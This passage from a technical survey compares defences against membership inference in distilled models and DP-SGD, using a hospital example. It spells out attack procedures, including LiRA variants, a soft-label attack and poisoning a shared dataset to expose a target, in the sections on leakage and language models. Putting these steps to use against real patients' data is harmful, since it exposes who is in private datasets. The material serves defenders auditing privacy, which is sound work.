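The paper claims that SEDMA needs a seventh of SELENA's time, but the measured time is about a sixth on the tabular datasets and two-fifths on CIFAR100.

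SEDMA's sub-models and student should together take only about as long as two ordinary runs, or 3.6 hours on CIFAR100, so something else took more than eight hours. Further training of the 35 combined models is a more likely cause than their labelling of the data, which is Nakai and colleagues' explanation, because labelling takes only one pass through the data per model, whereas an ordinary run makes 200 passes and also updates the parameters. KCD's times are also hard to explain, because its ten parts should take about as long as ten ordinary runs, but the measured times were equivalent to between three and six. A defender should time a small trial before using these figures to choose a method.

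The time saved is unlikely to matter to a hospital with tabular records and a single model, because even SELENA takes under eight minutes to train, but the saving matters more in an audit.

### Repeating the distillation

Another way to strengthen distillation is to repeat it. *Repeated Knowledge Distillation with Confidence Masking to Mitigate Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) describes a tool called RepKD in which each student becomes the teacher for the next. In each round, the defender also perturbs the teacher's confidence vectors before the student learns from them. The defender can trade accuracy for privacy by adjusting the number of rounds or the strength of the perturbation.

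The paper reports that RepKD made a black-box attack completely ineffective and greatly reduced the accuracy of a white-box attack, while lowering test accuracy by 0.6%. These results held even when the records used for distillation came from a different source than the private ones.

But RepKD, an extension of DMP, needs those other records, so it does not help a hospital that has only its private data. If the hospital used the private records in every round, each student after the first would learn from a teacher labelling records it had already been trained on. Cross-distillation and SELENA are designed to avoid this, so the hospital would have to split the data and train a new set of teachers for each round.

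## How distilled models still leak membership

Distillation defences rely on the intuition that a model can't leak a record it wasn't trained on. DMP applies this directly by training its student only on records outside the private dataset. KCD and SELENA apply a weaker version, in which the student trains on every private record but each record's label comes from models that weren't trained on it. Jagielski and colleagues tested the stronger version, using one teacher, one student and a separate reference dataset. They found that many of the teacher's training records were almost as exposed in the student as in the teacher.

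In theory, a distilled model can still leak membership. The defender trains the student on the teacher's soft labels, so the student can't contain any information about the private records that the teacher lacks. No attack on the student can therefore beat the best possible attack on the teacher. But the student may contain just as much of this information as the teacher does.

### Adapting the likelihood-ratio attack

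Jagielski and colleagues consider three settings. In the first, the teacher's training data is private and the attacker knows the reference records, as might happen with DMP and a public dataset. In the second, the student's training data is private and the teacher's is not, as when a hospital uses a general-purpose public model to label its own patients' records. The third is self-distillation, which the section on cross-distillation covered.

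For the first setting, they made two versions of LiRA, the attack that compares models trained with and without a record:

- **Transfer LiRA** trains only shadow teachers. The attacker fits the two normal curves to the shadow teachers' confidence in the record, then applies those curves to the student. This works only as far as the student and teacher make similar predictions, but the attacker doesn't need the reference dataset.
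- **End-to-End LiRA** also distils every shadow teacher into a shadow student and fits the curves to the shadow students. The attacker needs the reference dataset for this.

A hospital auditing its own model has the reference dataset and should use the second version.

| Dataset | Teacher's records | Student's records | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 30,000 | 14,725 | ResNet-9, an image classifier |
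| Purchase100 | 20,000 | 20,000 | Network with one hidden layer of 256 units |
| Texas100 | 20,000 | 20,000 | Network with one hidden layer of 512 units |
| WikiText103 (Wikipedia articles) | 500,000 | The remainder | Small language model with four layers |

The CIFAR10 total is below 50,000 because the researchers first removed duplicates. They trained 100 shadow models for most attacks and attacked more than 1,000 models, so they could calculate for each record how often the attack was right about whether a model had trained on it.

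### Records that gain little from distillation

On average, the attack had lower accuracy and a lower true-positive rate at low false-positive rates on students than on teachers. But the benefit of distillation varied widely between records. For the 5% that gained least, attack accuracy fell by less than eight percentage points on CIFAR10, five on Purchase100 and four on Texas100.

Some of those records may have been only slightly exposed in the teacher. If an attack on the teacher is right about a record only 53% of the time, distillation can't lower that by eight points. However, records that were more exposed in the teacher also tended to be more exposed in the student, so the people most at risk before distillation were often still at risk afterward. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that a defender should also make the teacher leak less, for example by training it with differential privacy.

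They also attacked the students with a simple threshold on the model's output, similar to one of the attacks used to evaluate DMP, but LiRA did significantly better. The attack accuracies in DMP's main results, all below 56%, therefore probably understate the risk, especially for unusual records.

### How other records carry the information

To find out how information about a record reaches a student that never sees it, Jagielski and colleagues designed an attack that uses only the teacher's soft labels for the reference records. It never queries any model about the person in question:

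1. The attacker trains shadow teachers with and without the target record.
2. Each shadow teacher labels the reference records. For each reference record, the attacker looks at the logit for the *target's* class, whatever the reference record's own class is. If the target is a picture of a bird, the attacker checks how bird-like each teacher finds a picture of a truck.
3. The attacker fits one normal curve to the logits from teachers trained with the target and another to those from teachers trained without it.
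4. The attacker keeps the ten reference records for which the two averages are furthest apart.
5. The attacker computes a likelihood ratio for each of these ten from the real teacher's soft labels, and multiplies the ratios together.

In the best-known example, the target is a CIFAR10 picture of a red parrot. Using only the teacher's soft labels for ten other pictures, the attack was right 73% of the time about whether the teacher had trained on the parrot. Only two of the ten showed birds, but the others had similar red hues, and a teacher trained on the parrot gave them a slightly higher probability of being birds. The attack was right 78% of the time for a yellow car and 74% for a yellow truck, and the most useful pictures for those targets were mostly of the same class as the target.

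This example uses invented hospital records. The rare patient from the LiRA example underwent a rare procedure. The reference dataset contains three other patients who did not. The table gives the probability the teacher assigns to the rare procedure for each of them.

| Reference record | Teacher trained with the rare patient | Teacher trained without | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: same unusual pair of diagnoses | 12% | 3% | 3.0 |
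| B: one of the two diagnoses | 8% | 3% | 1.7 |
| C: ordinary pneumonia | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0 |

The ratios assume that the teacher's labels match the first column of probabilities exactly, and that the rescaled confidences of both kinds of teacher have a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying the ratios gives 5.1, so an attacker who began with even odds would estimate an 84% chance that the rare patient was a member. This estimate is somewhat too high if the same random quirk of training affected both A and B, because multiplication treats them as independent evidence.

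A student trained on these labels learns to assign the rare procedure a probability of 12% for patient A and 8% for patient B. It will probably also assign that procedure a higher probability than it otherwise would for the rare patient, whose record resembles theirs. An attacker can detect the shift by querying the student on any of the three records.

The attack's success depends on the choice of both class and reference records. On CIFAR10, the attack did no better than guessing when neither choice was refined, but refining both gave a TPR of 0.1% at an FPR of 0.01%. That is ten times the TPR of guessing, but it still identifies only one member in 1,000. Exposure again varies widely between records, which the average doesn't show. On Texas100, the records most exposed in the teacher remained exposed through the soft labels alone.

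Attacks on the student worked better than this attack on the soft labels, even though the student learned everything from those labels. An ideal attack on the labels would do at least as well, so this one must miss some of the membership information in them. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that training a student makes that information easier to find, because the student interpolates between the reference records. Their attack on the labels also takes a lot of computation. They used 4,000 shadow models, although about 100 were enough to beat guessing.

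The same kind of leak affects services whose owners never meant to distil their models. An attacker can train a local copy on the service's answers and then attack the copy, so the service's logs will contain no query about the person being targeted.

### What increases the leakage

Leakage rises when the teacher's and student's datasets resemble each other. As described under cross-distillation, restoring CIFAR10's duplicates made the attack on the soft labels significantly more successful for the affected images. Removing duplicates does not remove the risk, because pictures that are not duplicates can also reveal membership. In the parrot example, the ten informative pictures share only a colour with the parrot.

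An attacker who can add records to the teacher's training data can make the leak worse by poisoning it. The attacker inserts mislabelled records that make the target more of an outlier and so increase its influence on the model. A hospital that contributes to a shared dataset could do this. Jagielski and colleagues tried it on CIFAR10 and found that it made many images easier to identify as members from the teacher. The soft labels also leaked more. They leaked about as much as they did for unpoisoned images that were equally exposed in the teacher, so distillation neither blocked nor amplified the effect of the poisoning.

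An attacker might also target the reference dataset. If it is public, they might add a near-copy of someone's record, and the teacher's label for the copy would reveal a lot about that person. Jagielski and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it. A defender who collects reference records from a public source should check them for near-duplicates of the private data, even if an earlier check of the source found none.

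Tampered training code can also undo SELENA's protection. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2025) reports a CIFAR10 test in which a standard audit of the model found a TPR of 1.72% at an FPR of 0.1%, while the attacker who supplied the code reached 99.73%. A defender therefore has to trust or inspect the code as well as audit the model.

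### Conflicting evidence on temperature

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr recommended raising the temperature to reduce leakage, but Jagielski and colleagues found that lowering it mildly reduced leakage. When they lowered the temperature from 4 to 0.1 on CIFAR10, End-to-End LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell by a factor of about four, and test accuracy barely changed.

Their explanation is that a low temperature pushes the soft labels towards ordinary labels, which leaves less room for the small probabilities that carry membership information. In the parrot example, those are the probabilities of "bird" for pictures of other things. They suspect that the earlier result came from a loss of accuracy, since a student that learns less from the teacher also leaks less. DMP's AlexNet results are consistent with this, because test accuracy and attack accuracy both fell as the temperature rose.

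The two teams used different attacks and mostly different temperatures, so neither result settles the question for a new dataset. A defender should test different temperatures in the audit rather than assume that a higher one is safer. Temperature gives no protection if the soft labels leak, because anyone who has them can reverse the scaling.

### The student's own training records

In the second setting, where the student's records are the private ones, the attacker's only obstacle is not knowing the exact soft labels the student learned. Jagielski and colleagues tested attackers who knew the exact teacher, knew only that it was one of a small set of models, or had to train a substitute on similar data. The attack weakened as the attacker knew less, but even with a substitute teacher, it had a TPR of up to 1% at an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR10, ten times the rate from guessing.

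This is stronger evidence of a risk to DMP's reference records than Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found in their own tests, where attacks did little better than guessing.

### What this means for cross-distillation

In cross-distillation, the teacher that produces a record's soft label never trained on that record, but the record did help train the teachers that labelled other records. Jagielski and colleagues did not attack such defences, so the following is an inference from their results, not an experimental finding.

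Suppose a hospital uses KCD with five parts and the rare patient's record is in part one. The teachers for parts two to five all trained on that record, and together they label 8,000 of the 10,000 records. Only the other records in part one get labels that the patient could not have influenced. Adding parts makes the teachers more accurate, but it also increases the share of labels each patient can influence, from 80% with five parts to 90% with ten.

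SELENA dilutes the influence. With 25 sub-models, of which ten label each record, about six of the ten that label any other patient's record trained on the rare patient. If patient A were in the private data too, A's soft label would give the rare procedure these probabilities:

| Defence | Rare patient is a member | Rare patient is not a member |
|---|---|---|
| KCD, A in a different part (80% chance) | 12% | 3% |
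| KCD, A in the same part (20% chance) | 3% | 3% |
| SELENA | about 8.4% | 3% |

These figures assume that one patient shifts every model by the same amount. Each SELENA sub-model trains on only 60% of the data, so one unusual patient may affect it more than the table suggests.

The student also trains on the rare patient's own record, whose soft label gives the rare procedure a probability of 27%. This probably keeps the student's answer for that record close to what a non-member would get, a safeguard that DMP's student lacks. The remaining traces would then be easiest to find in the student's answers about similar patients, such as A.

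Existing tests of SELENA are somewhat reassuring. When Tang and colleagues queried the student with slightly altered records, their attacks did a little worse than with the exact records. But those attacks did not compare the student's answers with those of shadow models trained with and without the record in question, which is what made the parrot detectable. Split-AI's theorem doesn't cover the problem either, because it concerns a single query about the record itself. Later researchers have audited SELENA with canaries, and the section "Comparison with differential privacy and other defences" covers those audits.

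An auditor can test for this leak without training any more models, because an ordinary LiRA audit already has shadow models that went through the whole defence with and without each tested record. For each tested record, the auditor can use these models to find the ten other records whose predictions differ most depending on whether the tested record was included, then query the released student on those ten. The auditor must choose the ten using only the shadow models, because choosing them based on the student's answers would produce false alarms.

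Poisoning also threatens cross-distillation more than ordinary training. An attacker who adds a correctly labelled copy of someone's record to the private data can create the duplicates that weaken KCD and SELENA. Keeping near-duplicates together, as recommended earlier, also helps against such copies.

### Six ways to distil a language model

Developers often use distillation to make language models smaller. A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it, so it produces a vector of probabilities for every position. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) tested six distillation techniques on instructions from seven kinds of task, including brainstorming, summarisation and classification.

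The researchers randomly divided 11,000 instructions and answers into a private half for training the teacher and a public half for the student. They checked that the halves contained no duplicates. The teachers came from the GPT-2, OPT and LLAMA-2 families and had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the students were smaller models from the same families. The researchers then used seven attacks to try to identify the teacher's training records from the student alone.

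None of the six techniques prevented leakage. The most successful attacks reached an AUC of between 64% and 83%, depending on the technique, where guessing achieves 50%. The best attack on the GPT-2 and OPT students compared the student's loss on a record with that of an unrelated public language model, which adjusts for how predictable the text is. Its AUC was about 98% on the GPT-2 teacher and about 68% on the largest GPT-2 student, so on the student the attack had less than two-fifths of the advantage over guessing that it had on the teacher.

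The difference was larger at low false-positive rates. At an FPR of 1%, the same attack identified 62% of members from the GPT-2 teacher. Across all attacks and distillation techniques, attacks identified an average of about 1.6% of members from the GPT-2 students and 1.8% from the OPT students. These averages include weak attacks, so the best attack on a student would do better, but distillation clearly made confident identification much harder for most records. Unlike Jagielski and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues did not measure the risk to each record separately, so their results don't show whether distillation left a few people unprotected.

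The techniques differ in what text the student learns from and how it measures its distance from the teacher, and both affected leakage:

- Training the student on text written by the teacher raised the TPR on OPT models by 32% at an FPR of 5% and by 67% at an FPR of 1%, relative to the other techniques. The teacher may repeat private sentences in its answers, and the student then trains on them directly.
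- Training on text written by the student also increased leakage. As its share rose from none to all of the training data, the AUC went from 69% to 76% on the largest GPT-2 student and from 76% to 83% on the largest OPT student.
- Reversing the KL divergence reduced leakage. The usual form for language models penalises a student mainly for missing what the teacher considers likely, while the reverse form penalises it mainly for predicting what the teacher considers unlikely.
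- Smaller students leaked less but were less useful. From the largest GPT-2 student to the smallest, the average AUC fell from 61% to 58%, and performance relative to the teacher fell from 86% to 78%.

### On-policy distillation and hidden answers

In on-policy distillation, the student model generates an answer to a question, and the teacher model computes next-token probabilities at each position in that answer. Training then adjusts the student's probabilities to match the teacher's. Some developers also give the teacher a reference answer that they withhold from the student. A hospital, for example, might include doctors' confidential notes on a case in the teacher's input but give the student only the case description.

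In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could find out which questions and reference answers the developer had used. For each of three subjects (mathematics, medical exam questions and programming), they trained five students with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. Attacks that measured the student's loss on the reference answer did little better than guessing, because the student was never trained to reproduce that answer. On one mathematics model, the loss attack's AUC was 51.6%.

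Their own attack looks at what the student writes:

1. The attacker trains eight shadow models by the same procedure, without the record in question.
2. The attacker gives the target model the question and the reference answer and has it write eight new answers.
3. For each token in these answers, the attacker compares the target's log-probability with the highest among the shadow models, given only the question and the preceding text.
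4. The attacker averages the differences, counting those in the target's favour in full and the others at 4% of their size.

In one mathematics experiment, the target beat all eight shadow models on only 7% of the tokens, so an ordinary average would have hidden the signal. A second version of the attack needs only the model's output text, with no probabilities. The table gives averages over the five students in each subject.

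| Subject | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Text only: AUC | Text only: TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90.2% | 45.2% | 77.7% | 24.3% |
| Medical questions | 86.9% | 50.2% | 75.0% | 26.4% |
| Programming | 85.5% | 44.1% | 72.4% | 21.9% |

Across all 15 students, the AUC averaged 87.5%. The best of the older attacks on each student averaged 61.4%, but this rose to 82.6% when Lu and colleagues ran the older attacks on the newly written answers. Most of the improvement therefore came from using those answers.

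The attacker in these tests knows the full record, the teacher, the starting model and the training settings, and has similar data for training the shadow models. The attack still works without some of this. Leaving the reference answer out of step 2 lowered the AUC on one mathematics model from 91.6% to 88.0%, and shadow models trained on a different mathematics dataset still gave AUCs between 72% and 88%. The figures at a 1% FPR are imprecise because each test had only 512 non-members, and 1% of those is about five false alarms.

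Lu and colleagues also tested two defences, LoRA and DP-LoRA, on one of the students. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. DP-LoRA combines this with differential privacy, at a nominal ε of about 8. Utility is the percentage-point change in test score compared with the model before distillation.

| Subject | Training | Utility | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
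| Mathematics | Full | +5.0 | 91.6% | 41.8% |
| Mathematics | LoRA | +2.5 | 64.6% | 9.8% |
| Mathematics | DP-LoRA | +1.7 | 49.0% | 1.4% |
| Medical questions | Full | +4.0 | 96.7% | 74.0% |
| Medical questions | LoRA | +2.5 | 78.7% | 26.8% |
| Medical questions | DP-LoRA | +0.04 | 50.4% | 2.3% |
| Programming | Full | +0.6 | 84.7% | 43.4% |
| Programming | LoRA | +0.1 | 65.9% | 14.6% |
| Programming | DP-LoRA | +0.1 | 51.0% | 2.7% |

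DP-LoRA stopped this attack, but it also removed almost all the benefit of training on medical questions. Its 1.7-point gain in mathematics is weak evidence that it preserves any benefit, since that is only four more correct answers out of 240 (30 questions with eight attempts each). LoRA kept more of the benefit but left about a quarter of the medical records identifiable. DP-LoRA's protection is an experimental result, not a guarantee, because an ε of 8 sets no limit on the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

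### Less copying, but a different measurement

In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about distillation. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 50 exactly. In their main experiment, a teacher with 12 billion parameters and a student with 1.4 billion trained on the same million web passages. The teacher memorised 0.33% of them and the student 0.07%. A model of the student's size trained without distillation memorised 0.17%.

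The student also reproduced only 18 (0.9%) of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised but the ordinary small model had not. It reproduced 50 when it trained on text written by the teacher instead of the teacher's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also found that training on the teacher's text is riskier.

Borkar and colleagues attribute the difference between the two small models to their training labels. Ordinary labels force a small model to become confident about passages it can't really predict, which it can do only by memorising them. With soft labels, the model is trained to match the teacher's probabilities, and it stays uncertain where it lacks the capacity to do so.

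They also found that a higher temperature reduced memorisation, whereas Jagielski and colleagues had found that it slightly increased membership leakage. The two results are compatible, because an attacker can detect that a model trained on a passage even if the model can't reproduce it. Zhang and colleagues found that membership attacks worked best on creative writing and brainstorming, with AUCs close to 90%. The attacks worked worst on tasks such as classification, where the AUC was below 60%, even though classification was among the tasks with the most memorisation. A low memorisation rate is therefore poor evidence that a model resists membership attacks.

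### What carries over to classifiers

The language-model results support the main finding from image and tabular data that a student can reveal records on which only its teacher trained. Simple loss attacks made the on-policy students look safe, just as a simple threshold made distilled classifiers look safer than they were. Hiding the probabilities did not stop the attack on language models, and it does not stop label-only attacks on classifiers.

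The size of the leak in language models does not carry over to classifiers. A language model's answer contains hundreds or thousands of tokens, each of which can add a little evidence of membership, while a classifier gives one confidence vector per query. A Texas100 classifier outputs only the probabilities of 100 procedures, so it can't reproduce a patient's record, and an attack based on newly written answers has no direct equivalent for it.

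On-policy distillation with hidden answers also differs from cross-distillation in that its teacher is given the correct answer to each record it helps the student learn, so the supervision is specific to that record. This is closer to self-distillation, where the teacher has trained on the records it labels. KCD and SELENA were designed to prevent teachers from labelling records they trained on, and the high TPRs in *Leaky Students* are not evidence that these defences fail.

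The benefit of a small student may not carry over to DMP, KCD and SELENA either, because their student usually has the same architecture as the teacher and so has enough capacity to copy the teacher's peculiarities. A defender could try a smaller student, which takes little compute on tabular data, and compare its accuracy and leakage with those of the full-sized one. Reversing the KL divergence in KCD and SELENA is another experiment that takes little compute. DMP's loss already uses the reverse form. Jagielski and colleagues trained their students with cross-entropy, so those students lacked this possible advantage.

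## Comparison with differential privacy and other defences

A hospital without public data has alternatives to distillation. It could stop training early, train the model against a simulated attacker, or alter the confidence vectors that users see. It could also train with differential privacy, the only one of these options with a provable privacy guarantee.

### Defences that adjust training or outputs

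**Early stopping** ends training before the model closely fits its training data. It needs no extra computation, and Song and Mittal recommend it as the baseline for any defence that gives up accuracy. Tang and colleagues compared it with SELENA, which distils an ensemble of overlapping models. When they stopped an undefended model early enough to match SELENA's attack accuracy, its test accuracy was 8.0 points lower than SELENA's on Purchase100, 11.0 points lower on CIFAR100 and 13.4 points lower on Texas100. When they stopped it at SELENA's test accuracy instead, attack accuracy was higher than for SELENA, at 66.0% against 55.1% on Texas100.

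**Adversarial regularisation** trains the classifier against a simulated attacker. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, who also designed the gradient attack, proposed it in 2018. In alternating steps, a small neural network learns to tell members from non-members, and the classifier learns to minimise

classification loss + λ × the simulated attacker's gain

A larger λ gives more privacy and less accuracy. The simulated attacker needs non-members to learn from, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr note that the method, like DMP, assumes a reference dataset that supplies them. A hospital without such a dataset would have to hold back some of its own records from training.

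The method is also hard to tune. On Purchase100, it lowered test accuracy by 4.7 points in Tang and colleagues' experiments but by 12.8 in Chourasia and colleagues'. Tang and colleagues found that it took 6 to 13 times as long as ordinary training. The defender can't spread the work over several processors, as SELENA allows, because there is only one model to train.

MemGuard adds noise to each confidence vector before the user sees it, without changing how the model is trained. The noise is designed to mislead a neural-network attack while keeping the predicted label the same, so test accuracy is the same as the undefended model's.

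MemGuard's noise leaves the predicted labels unchanged, so it has no effect on an attack that uses only those labels. On Purchase100, MemGuard lowered the accuracy of the best single-query attack from 67.3% to 58.7%, but the best label-only attack reached 65.8% with or without it. Chourasia and colleagues did not run label-only attacks on MemGuard and instead copied the undefended model's figures into their tables. They did the same for white-box attacks, since an attacker with the model file can compute the original confidence vectors. Sharma and colleagues add that MemGuard does not stop attacks that use the explanations some services return. MemGuard is also slow, taking about 0.7 seconds to answer each query in Tang and colleagues' test.

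The table gives Tang and colleagues' results, with the most accurate attack they found for each defence.

| Defence | Purchase100: test | Purchase100: attack | Texas100: test | Texas100: attack | CIFAR100: test | CIFAR100: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 67.3% | 52.3% | 66.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| MemGuard | 83.2% | 65.8% | 52.3% | 64.7% | 77.0% | 69.9% |
| Adversarial regularisation | 78.5% | 57.4% | 45.6% | 60.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
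| SELENA | 79.3% | 54.3% | 52.6% | 55.1% | 74.6% | 58.3% |

SELENA was more accurate than adversarial regularisation and leaked less on all three datasets, though only slightly less on CIFAR100. KCD, which labels each record with a teacher that did not train on it, also did better than adversarial regularisation on both tabular datasets. On CIFAR10, KCD was 5.9 points more accurate, but the best attack reached 56.2% against KCD and 55.2% against adversarial regularisation.

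Two newer defences also work on a single model. **RelaxLoss** stops the training loss from falling below a chosen level. If a batch's average loss is above that level, the training algorithm takes an ordinary step; otherwise, it takes a step that raises the loss. A level of 0.59, for example, corresponds to a confidence of about 55% in the correct class. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) describes a second component of RelaxLoss, which flattens the model's confidence vectors during training.

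**HAMP**, by Chen and Pattabiraman, combines two measures. During training, it uses softened labels and rewards high-entropy predictions, which makes the model less confident. When a user sends a query, it replaces the confidence vector with random numbers that preserve the ranking of the classes. The most likely class doesn't change, so this second measure has the same weakness as MemGuard.

### How DP-SGD works

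Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, limits what the model can learn from any one record. It changes the ordinary training step as follows:

1. The training algorithm draws a random batch of records and computes a separate gradient for each.
2. It *clips* each gradient. If the gradient's length exceeds a limit *C*, it shrinks the gradient to length *C*.
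3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random Gaussian noise to every parameter's total. The noise has a standard deviation of *σC*, where *σ* is called the noise multiplier.
4. It divides the result by the batch size and adjusts the parameters.
5. A program called an accountant works out the total privacy loss, ε, over all the steps.

If *g* is one record's gradient, the clipped version is

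*g* × min(1, *C* / length of *g*)

Suppose *C* is 1, and the rare patient's gradient has a length of 8 because the model fits that record badly. Clipping reduces its length to 1 and leaves a typical patient's gradient, with a length of 0.5, unchanged. The rare patient then has twice as much influence on the step as the typical one, rather than the 16 times as much it would have in ordinary training.

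Noise then hides each patient's remaining influence. With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in any direction is about as large as the biggest push one patient can give. If 500 patients in the batch each push the parameters by 0.5 in the same direction, their total push is 250. Noise of size 1 hardly changes that, so the model can still learn patterns that many patients share.

Each training step reveals a little about the records, so ε grows with the number of steps. Adding more noise lowers ε. Drawing a small random share of the records for each batch also lowers it, because any one patient is then absent from most steps.

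Clipping and noise both reduce accuracy. Clipping reduces the influence of the records the model has most to learn from. The noise affects every parameter, so its total length grows with the size of the model. With a million parameters and a noise multiplier of 1, it is about 1,000 times the clipping limit. A defender with a large dataset can offset the noise by using large batches, but a hospital with 10,000 records is limited to smaller ones.

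### What epsilon promises

The guarantee has the same form as PATE's, but here it covers everyone in the private data without requiring a separate public dataset.

It limits attacks in the same way. If the TPR is the probability that an attacker calls a patient a member when the training data includes the patient's record, and the FPR is that probability when it does not, then

TPR ≤ *e*^ε × FPR + δ

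The table applies this at an FPR of 0.1%, ignoring δ.

| ε | *e*^ε | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 403 | 40% |
| 8 | 2,981 | no limit (298%) |

Above an ε of about 6.9, the bound exceeds 100%, so it doesn't limit attacks at this FPR. Swapping the two datasets in the definition, the one with the patient and the one without, gives a second bound, but at an ε of 8 it only limits the TPR to 99.97%.

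As with PATE, the bound holds for each patient separately, including the most unusual one. It also holds if the attacker knows every other record and watches every training step.

A hospital's δ must be much smaller than one divided by its number of records. If a hospital with 10,000 records allowed a δ of 1/10,000, a procedure that published one patient's record at random would satisfy the definition. The usual guarantee also covers only one record, so for a patient with five stays, ε is five times as large. An ε of 1 becomes 5, and the bound at an FPR of 0.1% rises from 0.27% to about 15%. The hospital can avoid this by computing and clipping one gradient per patient instead of one per stay.

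### Why DP-SGD looked unusable

Tang and colleagues trained DP-SGD models with an ε of 4 and reported the most accurate ones. The attack figures are for attacks that use one query per record.

| Dataset | DP-SGD: test | SELENA: test | DP-SGD: attack | SELENA: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 56.0% | 79.3% | 52.8% | 53.3% |
| Texas100 | 39.1% | 52.6% | 53.8% | 54.8% |

On Purchase100, a model trained with DP-SGD was 23 points less accurate than one trained with SELENA, and attacks on it were only half a point less successful. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr likewise concluded that models trained with DP-SGD or PATE were too inaccurate to use.

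This comparison holds DP-SGD to a stricter standard than SELENA. An ε of 4 guarantees that no attack can identify more than about 5.5% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, while SELENA has no such guarantee. A defender willing to give up this guarantee could run DP-SGD with much less noise and judge it by the same attacks as SELENA. The comparison also used standard DP-SGD without later improvements, and it measured average attack accuracy, which is a poor measure of the risk to the most vulnerable patients.

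### Testing five defences on the worst cases

Aerni and colleagues corrected all three problems in a 2024 study on CIFAR10. They re-implemented HAMP, RelaxLoss, SELENA, data-free knowledge distillation (DFKD), and self-supervised learning, which first trains most of the network on images without their labels. None of the original evaluations of these defences had included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% test accuracy on CIFAR10.

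Their measure is the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% for the most vulnerable record. Measuring this directly takes a lot of compute. They used 20,000 undefended classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR10, to get a separate TPR for every image. The most vulnerable images were mislabelled (people labelled "truck"), ambiguous (a bird on a car) or atypical (a boat on land).

The researchers kept the computation manageable by using canaries, which are records designed to be as exposed as the most exposed natural ones. They replaced 500 of the 50,000 training images with canaries, usually images with a random wrong label. They trained 64 models for each defence. Every model trained on the other 49,500 images, and a coin flip decided whether it also trained on each canary. They then attacked each model, using the other 63 as shadow models. This gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members,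 so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false positives.

A mislabelled image makes a good canary because a model that has memorised it will give the wrong label a high probability, while a model that has not trained on it usually won't. Random wrong labels also have no pattern, so learning one canary does not help the model predict another. Using the 500 most exposed natural images instead would have understated the worst case, because their combined TPR was 63%, compared with 99.9% for the single most exposed image. The mislabelled canaries came close to 99.9%.

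For three of the defences, the researchers used LiRA, the attack that compares models trained with and without a record. The other two needed adapted attacks:

- **HAMP** randomises the confidence vector, so the attack uses labels only. It queries the model with 18 shifted and flipped copies of the image and records which ones the model classifies correctly. A simple classifier, fitted on the shadow models, turns those 18 answers into a membership score.
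- **Self-supervised learning** trains the network to produce similar internal representations for altered copies of the same image. The attack measures that similarity, which is higher for members. The canaries are unusual images from another dataset, because this training never uses the labels.

For defences that have a privacy setting, the researchers chose the setting that leaked the least while keeping test accuracy at 88% or higher. For SELENA, they used the published settings. The "ordinary images" results in the table come from the researchers' own standard test, LiRA on randomly chosen images, not from the papers that introduced the defences. The accuracies are from the models trained with canaries.

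| Defence | Test accuracy | TPR, ordinary images | TPR, canaries and adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| DFKD | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 3,558 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
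| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 180 million | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 1.1 billion | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

Aerni and colleagues conclude that none of the five defences is competitive with well-tuned DP-SGD. HAMP leaked the least of the five, but its TPR was more than ten times that of the first DP-SGD model, which had almost the same accuracy. All figures in the table come from black-box attacks except the canary figures for self-supervised learning, which come from white-box attacks.

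HAMP's 28.5% probably makes the defence look stronger than it is. LiRA's TPR more than doubled when the researchers removed the random confidence vectors and attacked the trained model directly. A hospital that hands over the model file can't rely on those vectors, because the recipient can skip the step that produces them.

### How the two distillation defences leaked

DFKD trains its student entirely on generated images. It looked like the safest of the five defences on ordinary images, with a TPR of 1.3%, but had the second-highest TPR on canaries, 72.2%. The student was never trained on a canary or its wrong label, so the information must have reached it through the teacher's soft labels for generated images. This result shows that visual inspection is a poor test of privacy, although earlier work had argued that such students are private because the generated images do not look like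 the training images. Aerni and colleagues did not work out how information about the wrong labels reaches the student, and their attempts to design an attack stronger than LiRA failed, so the true leakage could be higher.

SELENA resisted simple canaries better, with a TPR of 13.8% on mislabelled images alone. The TPR rose to 52.7% when each mislabelled image could also have a correctly labelled duplicate in the training data.

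As described in the section on SELENA, this happens because most of the sub-models that label a record have trained on its near-duplicate. Suppose patient X had procedure A but a clerk entered B, and patient Y has an almost identical record with the correct code. Y's soft label then leans towards B, and the student learns to predict B for both patients. If X had not been in the data, the student would have predicted A.

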